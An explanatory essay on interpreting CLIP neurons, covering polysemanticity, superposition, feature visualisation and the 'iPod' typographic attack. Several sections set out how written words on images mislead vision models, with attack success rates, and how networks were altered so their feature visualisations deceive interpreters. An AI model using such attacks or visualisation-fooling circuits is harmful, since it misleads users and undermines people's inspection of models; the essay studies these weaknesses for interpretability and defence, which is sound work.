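| Superficial overlap | Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip | iPods and tripods | No |

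The images that activate a neuron most strongly may not reveal that it responds to several concepts. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski et al., 2015) describes a unit that responds to flowers although none of its top nine images contains a flower. Another unit's top nine images all show human faces, but it also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion.

Even with a complete list of the images that excite a neuron, it can be hard to decide whether they are related. Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron for the years 2000 to 2012. They don't report whether it responds to iPods, flip phones and the fashions of the time, but suppose it does. Someone who hadn't thought of a period as a concept would wrongly call it polysemantic, and someone who saw mostly iPods at the top of the list would wrongly call it the iPod neuron. Calling a neuron polysemantic partly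 means judging that no single concept covers its images, and the observer may not have thought of the right one.

### How many of CLIP's neurons are polysemantic

Goh and colleagues judged 76 percent of their sample of 50 CLIP neurons interpretable. They classed another 18 percent (9 neurons) as polysemantic with interpretable facets and 6 percent (3 neurons) as uninterpretable.

With a sample of only 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for the polysemantic share is wide, from about 7 to 29 percent. RN50x4 has about 2,560 neurons in this layer, so about 190 to 730 of them would be polysemantic if that range applies to it.

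The larger problem is that the count depends on how people judged the strongest stimuli, and Goh and colleagues mention no second rater. A neuron with a second meaning that appears only at medium activations would probably have passed as interpretable, so the true share of polysemantic neurons may well be higher than 18 percent. Overlooked concepts, like the period in the example above, would instead make the count too high. The "interpretable" category also includes neurons with strong associations, so its neurons don't necessarily respond to only one concept.

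Raters can also be confident in a name that is wrong. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people named features of vision models from generated images and top photographs, and the researchers scored the names separately for the namer's confidence and for accuracy. They show features with every combination of high or low confidence and high or low accuracy, including some that people named confidently but inaccurately. These examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that names need testing even when raters are confident.

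Some evidence from language models suggests that a single description of a neuron tends to leave out some of its meanings. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings, describes each group, and then checks the descriptions against the activations and revises them. The resulting explanations match the activations significantly better than explanations written in one pass. This is probably partly because one-pass explanations miss some meanings. But repeated revision would improve an explanation even for a neuron with one meaning, so the gain doesn't measure how polysemantic the neurons are.

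### Superposition

Superposition is a leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to unrelated things. It means that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of an iPod. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern of activations across the layer. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are almost at right angles.

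Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and b is a set of constants. Each artificial feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the networks had 20 features and room for five without overlap. When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were active more rarely, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap. A version without the ReLU never did this, however rarely the features were active.

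A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose that two neurons store three features with the directions

- iPod: (0.8, 0.6)
- parking meter: (0.8, −0.6)
- snow: (−1, 0)

and that b is −0.3 for each feature. The activations in the table are the values of h, to which the model applies no non-linearity. The last three columns show what the network recovers.

| In the image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | iPod | Parking meter | Snow |
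|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking meter | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Snow | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| iPod and snow | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.8 for both an iPod and a parking meter, so no threshold on this neuron alone can tell them apart. If parking meters are ten times as common as iPods, an activation of 0.8 comes from an iPod only about one time in 11. The network can still distinguish them because neuron 2 is positive for one and negative for the other. When only the iPod is present, the parking meter also gets a score of 0.28 because the two activation patterns overlap. Adding the constant of −0.3 makes this score negative, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

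In the last row, the iPod and the snow nearly cancel out, and the network recovers neither. Superposition causes such errors, but they are uncommon when features are rare. If snow appears in 1 percent of images regardless of whether they show an iPod, the network misses 1 percent of the iPods and gains room for a third feature. The errors would be much more common for features that often occur together.

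Olah and colleagues found something similar in a real network. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. The network had a clean car detector before it mixed the car feature with others, which suggests that the mixture is not just a failure to learn the difference. But this is one case in one network, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their own findings carry over from toy models to real networks.

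### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, and superposition is one possible explanation for it, although researchers sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least some neurons have to carry more than one feature. But a neuron that carries more than one feature doesn't prove that the layer stores more features than it has neurons.

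Suppose the two neurons store only two features, an iPod with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a parking meter with the direction (0.71, −0.71). Neuron 1 again responds equally to both, so it is polysemantic, but only because the features don't line up with the neurons. There are as many neurons as features, and the two directions are at right angles, so the strength of each feature can be recovered (up to rounding) even when an image contains both objects. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 gives the strength of the iPod feature. Subtracting neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's and multiplying by 0.71 gives that of the parking meter.

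Networks could also store information in ways that don't correspond to directions, so we can't conclude from a polysemantic neuron that its layer has no capacity left.

A single activation of 0.8 is ambiguous in both examples, but the cause of the ambiguity matters when trying to recover the separate features. The right weighted sums of two neurons can recover two features perfectly, but no weighted sums can recover three. Researchers then need a method that allows for more features than neurons, such as a sparse autoencoder.

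### Generating images to tell the cases apart

A neuron that fires for two kinds of photograph might be responding to two concepts or to a feature the photographs share. Cat eyes and car headlights look somewhat alike, so unit 4e:55, which fires for both cats and cars, could in principle be detecting pairs of shiny circles. More photographs of cats and cars may not settle this, because nearly all of them show eyes or headlights.

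Feature visualisation offers a way to find out. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. In its simplest form, it looks for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ is the weight of that penalty. The penalty, or some other constraint, is necessary. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explain that without one the result is mostly noise and fine repeated patterns that never occur in photographs but still excite the neuron strongly. With a suitable constraint, the images for unit 4e:55 show a complete cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the metal and corners of a car. Goh and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to cats or cars, and not to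 a shape that both have.

The basic method usually produces only one image, which may show a single facet or a nonsensical blend of several. Nguyen and colleagues therefore started from different kinds of photograph instead of noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. For one unit in an earlier layer, the basic method produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond to fur. The photographs that activated it supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Rewarding variety can also mislead, because it sometimes adds eyes or other details unrelated to the neuron.

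For CLIP, Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualisation, which steers the image towards a chosen theme such as written text, logos, faces or indoor scenes. They collect images of the theme and train a linear probe on an earlier layer to distinguish them from ordinary photographs. They then maximise

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the activations in the earlier layer and f is the rest of the calculation up to the neuron, so f(g(x)) is the neuron's activation. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much a small increase in each earlier activation would raise the neuron's activation. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and w holds the probe's weights, which are high for earlier activations typical of the theme.

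The gradient helps keep the image from filling with parts of the theme that don't affect the neuron. As an invented example, suppose the theme is handwriting and two earlier units, one for pen strokes and one for lined paper, both have an activation of 2 and a probe weight of 1. If the gradient is 0.5 for pen strokes and 0 for lined paper, the second term of the objective is 1, all of it from the pen strokes. With the simpler term wᵀg(x), lined paper would count as much as pen strokes, and the image might fill with it. Goh and colleagues report that the version with the gradient gives far better images.

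For the iPod neuron, the text theme might produce "iPod", or "pod", "tripod" and other words that would reveal a conjoined neuron. A product theme might separate the device from its headphones. But the researcher has to choose the themes, and wouldn't think to try street furniture without already suspecting parking meters. A set of sensible-looking facets therefore doesn't rule out others.

### How far to trust generated images

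Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, because everything in the generated image is there to make the neuron fire more. This is an advantage over photographs, in which an iPod usually appears with a hand, a table or a pair of headphones. But a generated image may excite a neuron in a different way from any photograph.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this can happen by building networks in which it does. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from generated images with 99.49 percent accuracy. In their illustration, the altered unit responds to feathers in photographs and to donuts in generated images, so its visualisation shows a donut even though the unit ignores donuts in photographs. With circuits like this on every unit of the last layer, the network's accuracy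 on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A different method made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

Somebody has to tamper with a network to create these cases, and nobody has suggested that CLIP contains such circuits. The more relevant test used an unmodified InceptionV1. For each class, such as cats, the researchers compared the activations produced by photographs of the class with those produced by the visualisation of its output unit. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as dissimilar to those for the cat visualisation as to those for photographs of other things. The similarity between cat photographs and the cat visualisation increased only in the last third.

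Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. Some difference would be unsurprising in the earliest layers, where a drawing-like image and a photograph differ in colour and texture.

They accept that point, but the mismatch also appears in middle layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble a cat. However, the test covered only one visualisation method and only units in the last layer. It shows that photographs and generated images take different paths through the network to the unit. This gives a reason to doubt the generated image, but it doesn't prove that the image suggests the wrong concept.

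Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose that we know the lowest and highest activations a neuron can have and an image that produces each. We can always guess the midpoint for any new image, and the error will never exceed half the range:

|f(x) − guess| ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error. For any neuron, there could be another with the same two images and the same two values that behaves very differently in between. If the iPod neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 20, a parking meter could score close to 0 or close to 20 even when the visualisation of an iPod is perfect. The proof concerns guarantees and doesn't measure how often people who rely on a visualisation go wrong in practice.

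Later experiments with people suggest that visualisations are useful to some extent. In a study with 174 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested whether people could predict which of two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered, would excite a unit more. The visualisation method and the network both significantly affected how often they chose correctly. But the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a known class, and a participant could do well at choosing between two versions of the same photograph without knowing that the unit also responded to something else.

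*VITAL* (2025) introduced a method that produces more natural images, and participants in a 58-person study found its visualisations easier to understand than those of an earlier method, MACO. For neurons inside the network, participants rated how well the generated image matched photographs that strongly excited the neuron. This is a sensible way to test whether a visualisation is clear, but a poor way to test whether the neuron responds to only one concept. If a neuron responds to both iPods and parking meters but its strongest photographs all show iPods, a visualisation that reveals the parking meters gets a lower score than one that shows an iPod.

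In *PURE* (2024), Dreyer and colleagues also split a neuron into purer features, using the circuits that activate it. For a neuron like 4e:55, photographs of cats and cars should depend on different earlier units. Dreyer and colleagues report that their method separates features better than methods based on neuron activations. However, they used CLIP to evaluate feature visualisations, so their evidence depends partly on the kind of image that Geirhos and colleagues question.

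Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore what a neuron might respond to, but not to confirm it, and always alongside other evidence such as photographs. By that standard, there is good evidence that unit 4e:55 is polysemantic, because photographs of both cats and cars excite it. A generated image of an iPod would be a reason to test the iPod label on photographs, but not a substitute for that test.

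### The neuron for terrorism and Islam

A misread label does more harm when the associations concern people. Goh and colleagues describe a CLIP neuron that responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack", "horror" and "afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". They think the association extends beyond this neuron. They compared CLIP's image embeddings of written words, after subtracting the average embedding of 10,000 English words to remove what all such images share. The embedding of "terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with that of "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror".

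The neuron most likely reflects an association between Islam and terrorism in the images and captions that CLIP learned from. It is not evidence that the two are connected in the world or in any particular picture. If a moderator called it "the terrorism neuron" and used it to flag images, the system could flag a page of religious text or a sign outside a mosque. Calling it "the Islam neuron" would also be a mistake, because the system could then count a news photograph containing the word "attack" as a picture of Muslims.

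A low base rate of images about terrorism would make the first mistake worse. Suppose a collection contains 20 images about terrorism and 2,000 of ordinary Muslim life, and the neuron exceeds the threshold for 90 percent of the terrorism images but only 10 percent of the others. It would flag 18 images about terrorism and 200 of ordinary Muslim life, so about 92 percent of the flagged images would show people who have nothing to do with terrorism. These figures are invented, since Goh and colleagues report the neuron's response to written words, not its error rates on photographs.

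Raising the threshold might not fix this, because Goh and colleagues don't report that the religious words excite the neuron less than the violent ones. A more careful name, such as "terrorism/Islam neuron", wouldn't make its activation usable as a detector of either, and some readers would take the slash to mean that the two belong together. Goh and colleagues point out that having a neuron for a sensitive topic doesn't in itself make a network prejudiced. For instance, a neuron that responds to hate speech might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. But they regard such neurons as a warning sign, and a high activation of this one doesn't justify any claim about the people in a photograph.

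## The pictured object and the written word

The object claim is that the neuron signals the device itself and not its written name. A neuron can respond consistently to one concept without meeting this claim, because an object and its name are closely related. CLIP's multimodal neurons, for example, respond to both.

Suppose a collection contains 100 photographs of iPods and 300 images in which only the word "iPod" appears, such as receipts, shop signs and screenshots of news articles. If the iPod neuron's activation exceeds the threshold for all of these images and no others, its precision for the topic of iPods is 100 percent, but only a quarter of the images above the threshold show an iPod. Raising the threshold would increase that share only if the device activated the neuron more strongly than the word did.

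### Why training on captions rewards reading

CLIP's training rewards the image encoder for matching pictures with their captions, not for naming the objects in a picture. For an image xᵢ with the caption tᵢ, training reduces the quantity

loss(xᵢ) = −log [exp(s · cos(f(xᵢ), g(tᵢ))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(f(xᵢ), g(tⱼ)))]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. (A second term does the same for each caption over all images.) Take a photograph of a closed box with "iPod" printed on it, captioned "iPod, new in box", and suppose that only one other caption competes, with a cosine of 0.24. If the encoder ignores the print, the right caption has a cosine of 0.20. If it reads the print, the cosine is 0.26. With s at 100, reading raises the probability of the right caption from 1.8 to 88 percent and cuts the loss from 4.0 to 0.13.

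The loss depends only on the cosine similarity, so it would fall by the same amount if the encoder had raised the cosine by recognising the device. Training would penalise the encoder for treating the device and its name alike only if other captions in the batch distinguished between them. Such captions, like "an apple with a note that says iPod", are presumably rare on the internet.

OpenAI did not intend CLIP to read. Goh and colleagues, in their author contribution notes, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that it was learning to read. OpenAI attributed the resulting weakness to training on images and text together, The Decoder reported.

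Text in an image can help CLIP classify the image when the text is correct. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest by Rohin Shah of DeepMind, describes an experiment by Stanislav Fort on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Fort added a picture of a handwritten sticker with the correct category to every test image, and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37 to 100 percent.

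The choice of training pairs also seems to matter. *SCAM* (2025) introduced a test set of 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a note with an unrelated handwritten word. A model is correct if it scores the object's name above the written word. One Vision Transformer design was correct on 88.7 percent of the photographs after training on a large pool of image–text pairs called CommonPool. It was correct on only 71.2 percent after training on a subset of the pool that an OpenAI CLIP model had selected for close matches between image and text. Pictures that contain the words of their own captions should pass such a filter easily, so they probably make up a larger share of the subset. But the better-matched pairs may also have produced a more capable model overall, which might therefore be better at reading.

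### The apple and the meerkat

In the best-known iPod result, CLIP first classified a Granny Smith apple correctly. The researchers then taped a piece of paper with "iPod" handwritten on it to the apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod "with near certainty", according to the Alignment Newsletter.

Goh and colleagues also show a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" overlaid eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent and the right answer, "meerkat", only 0.2 percent. The next most likely ImageNet class was "weasel" at 0.5 percent, followed by "hamster" and "remote control" at 0.4 percent each. "Mongoose" got 0.1 percent.

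The written word has the most influence on the output, but the animal still affects it. Four of the five runners-up are small furry mammals, which would be an odd coincidence if CLIP had registered only the writing. The probabilities also exaggerate the word's lead. If they come from zero-shot classification with s at 100, a cosine only about 0.06 higher is enough to make "iPod" roughly 500 times as probable as "meerkat".

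Single pictures don't show how often such attacks work, so the researchers automated them. They placed each attack word at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and counted a success when the target class became the most likely one. Images that CLIP had already assigned to the target class did not count. Without any added words, it classified 74.2 percent of the images correctly. With linear probes as the classifier, four of the attacks had these results:

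| Word on the image | Target class | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% | 7.59% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% | 8.33% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% | 8.44% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% | 6.99% |

In the article's text, the researchers also report a 97 percent success rate for the most successful attacks, which changed about 7 percent of the pixels. This rate is higher than any of these four figures, and they don't specify there which classifier it refers to. It may be a zero-shot result, since they tested the attacks both zero-shot and with linear probes.

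None of the four attacks uses the full name of its target class. The word "meow", for example, made CLIP classify almost half of the images as Siamese cats. CLIP evidently responds to a word's associations as well as its spelling. A test of whether an iPod neuron responds to writing should therefore include "music player" and "Apple" as well as "iPod".

Goh and colleagues also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word, such as "green" printed in red. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink colour don't match. CLIP can't take longer over a harder image, and its error rate was very high.

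These results all describe the output of a whole classifier, and Goh and colleagues report no neuron's activation for the apple or the meerkat. The word may have changed the classification because one neuron for iPods responded strongly to it, or because hundreds of neurons each responded a little. Other neurons could even produce the error while an iPod neuron does not respond to writing at all. Finding out would require measuring the neuron's activation on images of the device without the word and of the word without the device.

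### The finance neuron

The researchers linked some attacks to particular neurons. OpenAI describes neuron 1330, the finance neuron, which responds to images of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers made the neuron fire by writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog, which CLIP then classified as a piggy bank. This is the closest documented parallel to an iPod neuron that fires for a labelled apple.

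Someone who looked only at photographs that excite this neuron might call it "the piggy bank neuron". They would then take its high activation on the picture of the dog as evidence of a piggy bank that wasn't there. "Finance neuron" is a better name because it covers both the piggy bank and the dollar signs. But it doesn't identify an object, so it doesn't help someone who needs to find piggy banks. The name "iPod neuron" could hide the same problem, since "iPod" can refer to a device or a brand.

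The attack doesn't show that the neuron alone caused CLIP's answer. Dollar signs on a picture change the activations of every neuron that responds to money, symbols or writing in general, and any of these could have made CLIP more likely to answer "piggy bank". Isolating the effect of neuron 1330 would require changing only its activation.

The fact that a neuron responds to both a thing and a word is a poor guide to how often the word will change CLIP's answer. Three of the four attacks in the table came from the search for text-sensitive neurons, and they succeeded on 95.4, 46.5 and 36.4 percent of the images. The most successful attack came from the neuron for waste containers, which also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The dollar signs had the lowest success rate in the table, even though OpenAI uses them as its example of an attack through a neuron.

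### Whether CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah advised against describing the apple result by saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. The classifier has CLIP complete a caption such as "an image of" with one of the ImageNet class names, and the list has no entry for a Granny Smith apple with a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. CLIP may detect all of that and still output "iPod" because it is the best match on the list.

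The zero-shot formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the picture of the labelled apple has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of an iPod" and 0.22 with "a photo of an apple" (all cosines here are invented). With s at 100 and only these two captions, the probability of "iPod" is 99.3 percent. If we add the caption "a photo of an apple with a note saying iPod", with a cosine of 0.31, the new caption gets 98.2 percent and "iPod" falls to 1.8 percent, although the picture and its embedding have not changed. Any added caption that fits the picture much better would have this effect.

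Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied that tests had already settled the matter. He thought these were attacks "only in the most generous interpretation possible" and that CLIP deserved credit for being able to read the note. He also pointed out that a class name without context can be ambiguous, such as "crane" in ImageNet, which could mean a bird or a machine. He linked to tests in which better captions significantly reduced the errors, and Shah concluded that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

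The prompt tests are good evidence that the embedding contains more than the single answer "iPod", but weaker evidence that CLIP has understood the scene. A caption that mentions both an apple and an iPod might score highest just because it contains both words. A stricter test would add the caption "an iPod with a note saying apple" and check whether CLIP still chose correctly. Whoever writes the captions also has to expect the note, so a shop that sorts photographs by a list of product names would still file the apple under iPods.

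Better captions don't change a single neuron's response to an image, because the image encoder computes every activation before CLIP compares the image with any caption. If the iPod neuron fires for the note, it fires equally strongly whatever captions the user offers. Shah's objection is a reason not to accuse CLIP of a crude mistake, but a person who concludes from the high activation that the picture shows a device would still be wrong.

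### Reading both labels from the final layer

Later experiments tested more directly whether CLIP retains both the object and the word. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied five Vision Transformers from OpenCLIP, a family of openly available models trained the same way as CLIP. Besides the image patches, these models process a class token, an extra position that collects information from the patches and supplies the embedding.

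Hufe and colleagues took images from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written class. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99 percent in the final layer of every model. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The researchers show it only as a curve, without a figure for the final layer, so we can't say exactly how much more accurate the word probe was there.

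The 99 percent means that a classifier trained to identify the word can do so reliably when it has only 100 possible words to choose from. It doesn't mean that the word determines CLIP's answer 99 percent of the time. In zero-shot classification of the same kind of image, CLIP still named the right object 47 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the model.

The results in *SCAM* provide further evidence that information about the object survives in the image encoder's output. They cover several versions of LLaVA, which passes this output to a language model that answers questions about the picture. All of them use the same OpenAI encoder, a CLIP Vision Transformer. When that encoder alone had to choose between the name of the object and the handwritten word, it chose the object in only 33.9 percent of the photographs. LLaVA 1.6 with the largest language model chose the object in 84.9 percent.

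A language model can only guess at an object that the encoder has lost, so this result fits Shah's suspicion well, but the comparison isn't exact. LLaVA receives the encoder's output for every patch, whereas CLIP's own classification uses only the embedding, so the object may be preserved mainly in the patch outputs. LLaVA was also asked explicitly which entity the image depicts. With two smaller language models, it chose the object only about 58 percent of the time, so having the information available didn't ensure that it chose the object.

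### Attention heads that read

Some parts of CLIP specialise in passing on written words, and the ones researchers have located are mostly attention heads rather than neurons. An attention head computes how much each position in the image contributes to another position, then adds a whole list of numbers at the receiving position. Each layer of a Vision Transformer has several heads running in parallel.

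To find the heads that read, Hufe and colleagues put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where the class token directed its attention in each head. For one image x, a head's score is

score(x) = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

and they added this up over all the photographs. If a head gives the patches with text a weight of 0.30 and all other patches together 0.10, its score for that image is 0.75. Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few had scores more than two standard deviations above the average, and all of these were in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after those layers.

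Hufe and colleagues then switched heads off, beginning with the highest score, by setting what they add to the class token to zero. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. In the smallest model this left 8 of 144 heads switched off, and in the largest 26 of 576. For comparison, they also tried finding the text in each image with a separate program and blurring it. The zero-shot accuracy for the object, in percent, was:

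| Model | No added word | Misleading word | Same, text heads off | Same, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Switching off a small share of the heads recovered between 60 and 73 percent of the lost accuracy. The other heads must therefore carry enough information to identify the object in most of these images. This is indirect evidence that the unaltered model's final layer also contained that information, because each head adds its contribution to the class token without deleting those of the other heads. It isn't proof, since later layers can react to the written word and change what the earlier ones contributed.

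Turning off the text heads also impairs useful reading. When the smallest model had to pick the word in an image from a short list, its accuracy fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent with these heads off. For a model that reads documents, this would be a large loss in exchange for ignoring misleading notes.

Head 5 in layer 6 of the smallest model directs more attention to the patches when an image contains text. This measure alone ranked an image with added text above one without in 88.7 percent of comparisons. The researchers also found watermarks and copyright notices in unaltered images that scored highly. The head seems to respond to writing in general, so it could contribute to an iPod neuron's response without being specific to iPods.

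Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined what each attention head passes on as well as where it attends. They trained a second network, a sparse transcoder, to predict what a layer of heads contributes from a limited number of active features, with a separate set of features for each head. They label these features "neurons" in their figures, but the features are learned by the transcoder and are not units of CLIP.

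For each feature c, they took the N images that activate it and computed how similar those images are to one another on average, according to CLIP:

clarity(c) = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ))

High-clarity features respond to images that look alike, such as those of mallards or those of film cameras, while low-clarity features respond to images that share little except similar strings of letters, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Many heads have mostly one kind of feature, so Liu and colleagues distinguish semantic heads from lexical heads.

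Using CLIP's embeddings for this is a little awkward because written words influence them too. Two unrelated photographs that both contain the word "iPod" might have similar embeddings, and a feature that responds to the word would then seem semantic. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with a second measure of how strongly the patches containing text support each feature. In the late layers, the heads that score high on this measure tend to have low clarity.

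Turning the lexical heads' attention away from the image patches raised object accuracy on all four sets of images with misleading words. When the heads were chosen by the second measure, average accuracy across five models rose from 55.1 to 70.8 percent on one set of photographs with handwritten notes and from 45.6 to 75.8 percent on another. It fell by 0.4 points on ordinary images. Choosing the heads by clarity alone raised accuracy on the second set of photographs to 82.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.0 point on average and by as much as 2.9 points in the largest model.

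These results show that reading and recognising objects are partly separate inside CLIP, but not that they stay separate in its neurons. Liu and colleagues select only the heads with the most extreme scores and leave those in between unassigned. A feature that responds to both an iPod and its name could come from one of the unassigned heads, or could form wherever a later neuron combines the outputs of lexical and semantic heads. The Spider-Man and finance neurons are in a ResNet, whose convolutional layers have no attention heads, so neither study shows how written words reach those neurons.

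However, the method can test whether a neuron in a Vision Transformer responds to written words and pictured objects by different routes. If turning off the text heads reduced the neuron's activation at the class token to almost nothing for the labelled apple but left it high for a photograph of an iPod, then the response to the label would depend on reading the text, and the response to the iPod would come by another route.

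### How far newer models are misled

The weakness extends beyond the CLIP models of 2021. *SCAM* covers 99 CLIP-type models, and handwritten notes reduced their accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. OpenAI's original RN50 fell from 97.8 to 36.6 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50 percent, so RN50 chose the word more often than the object. The models made more errors when the note took up more of the picture.

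Models that answer questions in words varied widely in how far their scores fell. GPT-4o fell only from 99.5 to 96.8 percent, while the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 99.4 to 84.7 percent. Size alone doesn't protect a model, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, fell from 98.9 to 71.0 percent and did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

A good result on notes of this kind doesn't guarantee resistance to other misleading words. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four models on the SCAM photographs and on two harder sets. In SceneTAP, a program chooses words and places them so that they fit the scene. In the other, a vision-language model composes misleading text to suit each picture. The percentages of correct answers were:

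| Model | Handwritten notes | Text fitted to the scene | Text composed by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

GPT-4.1-mini was almost perfect on the handwritten notes but wrong on nearly half of the images in the hardest set. Some of these errors would have occurred without any added text. In a sample of 600 images drawn equally from the three sets, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9 percent accuracy without the misleading text and 57.1 percent with it. Lu and colleagues did not test any models from 2026, so these figures may overstate the problem in the newest systems.

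They used the same 600 images to find out what makes the text misleading. Changing the text's appearance, for instance by blurring it, rotating it or using another font, raised accuracy only to 64.6 percent, while changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6 percent. The second figure is an average over five methods, two of which removed the text completely, so it mixes the effect of different text with that of no text. But a second experiment used only real words as replacements, and words irrelevant to the question brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. It made little difference whether those words fitted the picture. A word seems to mislead these models mainly when it offers an answer to the question.

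A model can therefore learn to give the right answer despite a misleading note, but this doesn't show whether its neurons respond to the note. A neuron in the image encoder typically responds before the question has any effect, and the language model may correct for that response later. GPT-4o's 96.8 percent is compatible with an image encoder in which many neurons fire for written names.

### Multimodal neurons in a language model

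Researchers also use "multimodal neuron" in a different sense. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* studies neurons in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Its weights stayed fixed when researchers connected it to an image encoder. Some of its neurons respond to what a picture shows and make a matching word more likely to come next, such as "horse" for a picture of a horse.

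The paper compares this with the Molyneux problem, an old philosophical question about whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. In 2011, researchers found that people could not do this immediately after surgery restored their sight, but learned to do it within days.

In GPT-J, "multimodal" means that a neuron links the content of an image to the model's written output. Unlike a multimodal neuron in CLIP, it need not respond to writing in an image. If it raises the score for "iPod" when it receives a photograph of the device, one would still have to test it on the apple with the note, because it would promote the same word whether the image encoder had passed on the device or the handwriting.

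## Whether the network uses the neuron for the concept

The use claim is that CLIP relies on the iPod neuron when it classifies an image as an iPod. The attack on the picture of the dog couldn't show whether CLIP relies on the finance neuron, because the dollar signs changed many neurons' activations at once.

### Correlation without use, and use without correlation

For the last convolutional layer of a CLIP ResNet, Goh and colleagues approximate the match between an image and a caption t as

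score(t) ≈ xᵀW g(t) / (‖x‖ ‖g(t)‖)

where x is the list of the layer's activations, g(t) is the caption's embedding and W is a fixed matrix. The approximation ignores where in the image each activation occurs. If we also set aside the lengths in the denominator, each neuron adds to a caption's score its activation times a weight, and the weight depends on the caption.

Suppose the iPod neuron has an activation of 10 for every iPod and 0 for everything else, and its weight is 0.3 for every caption on the list. For a picture of an iPod, it adds 3 points to the score of every caption, including "iPod", "remote control" and "apple". CLIP's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same. The neuron detects iPods perfectly, but CLIP doesn't use it to choose between these captions.

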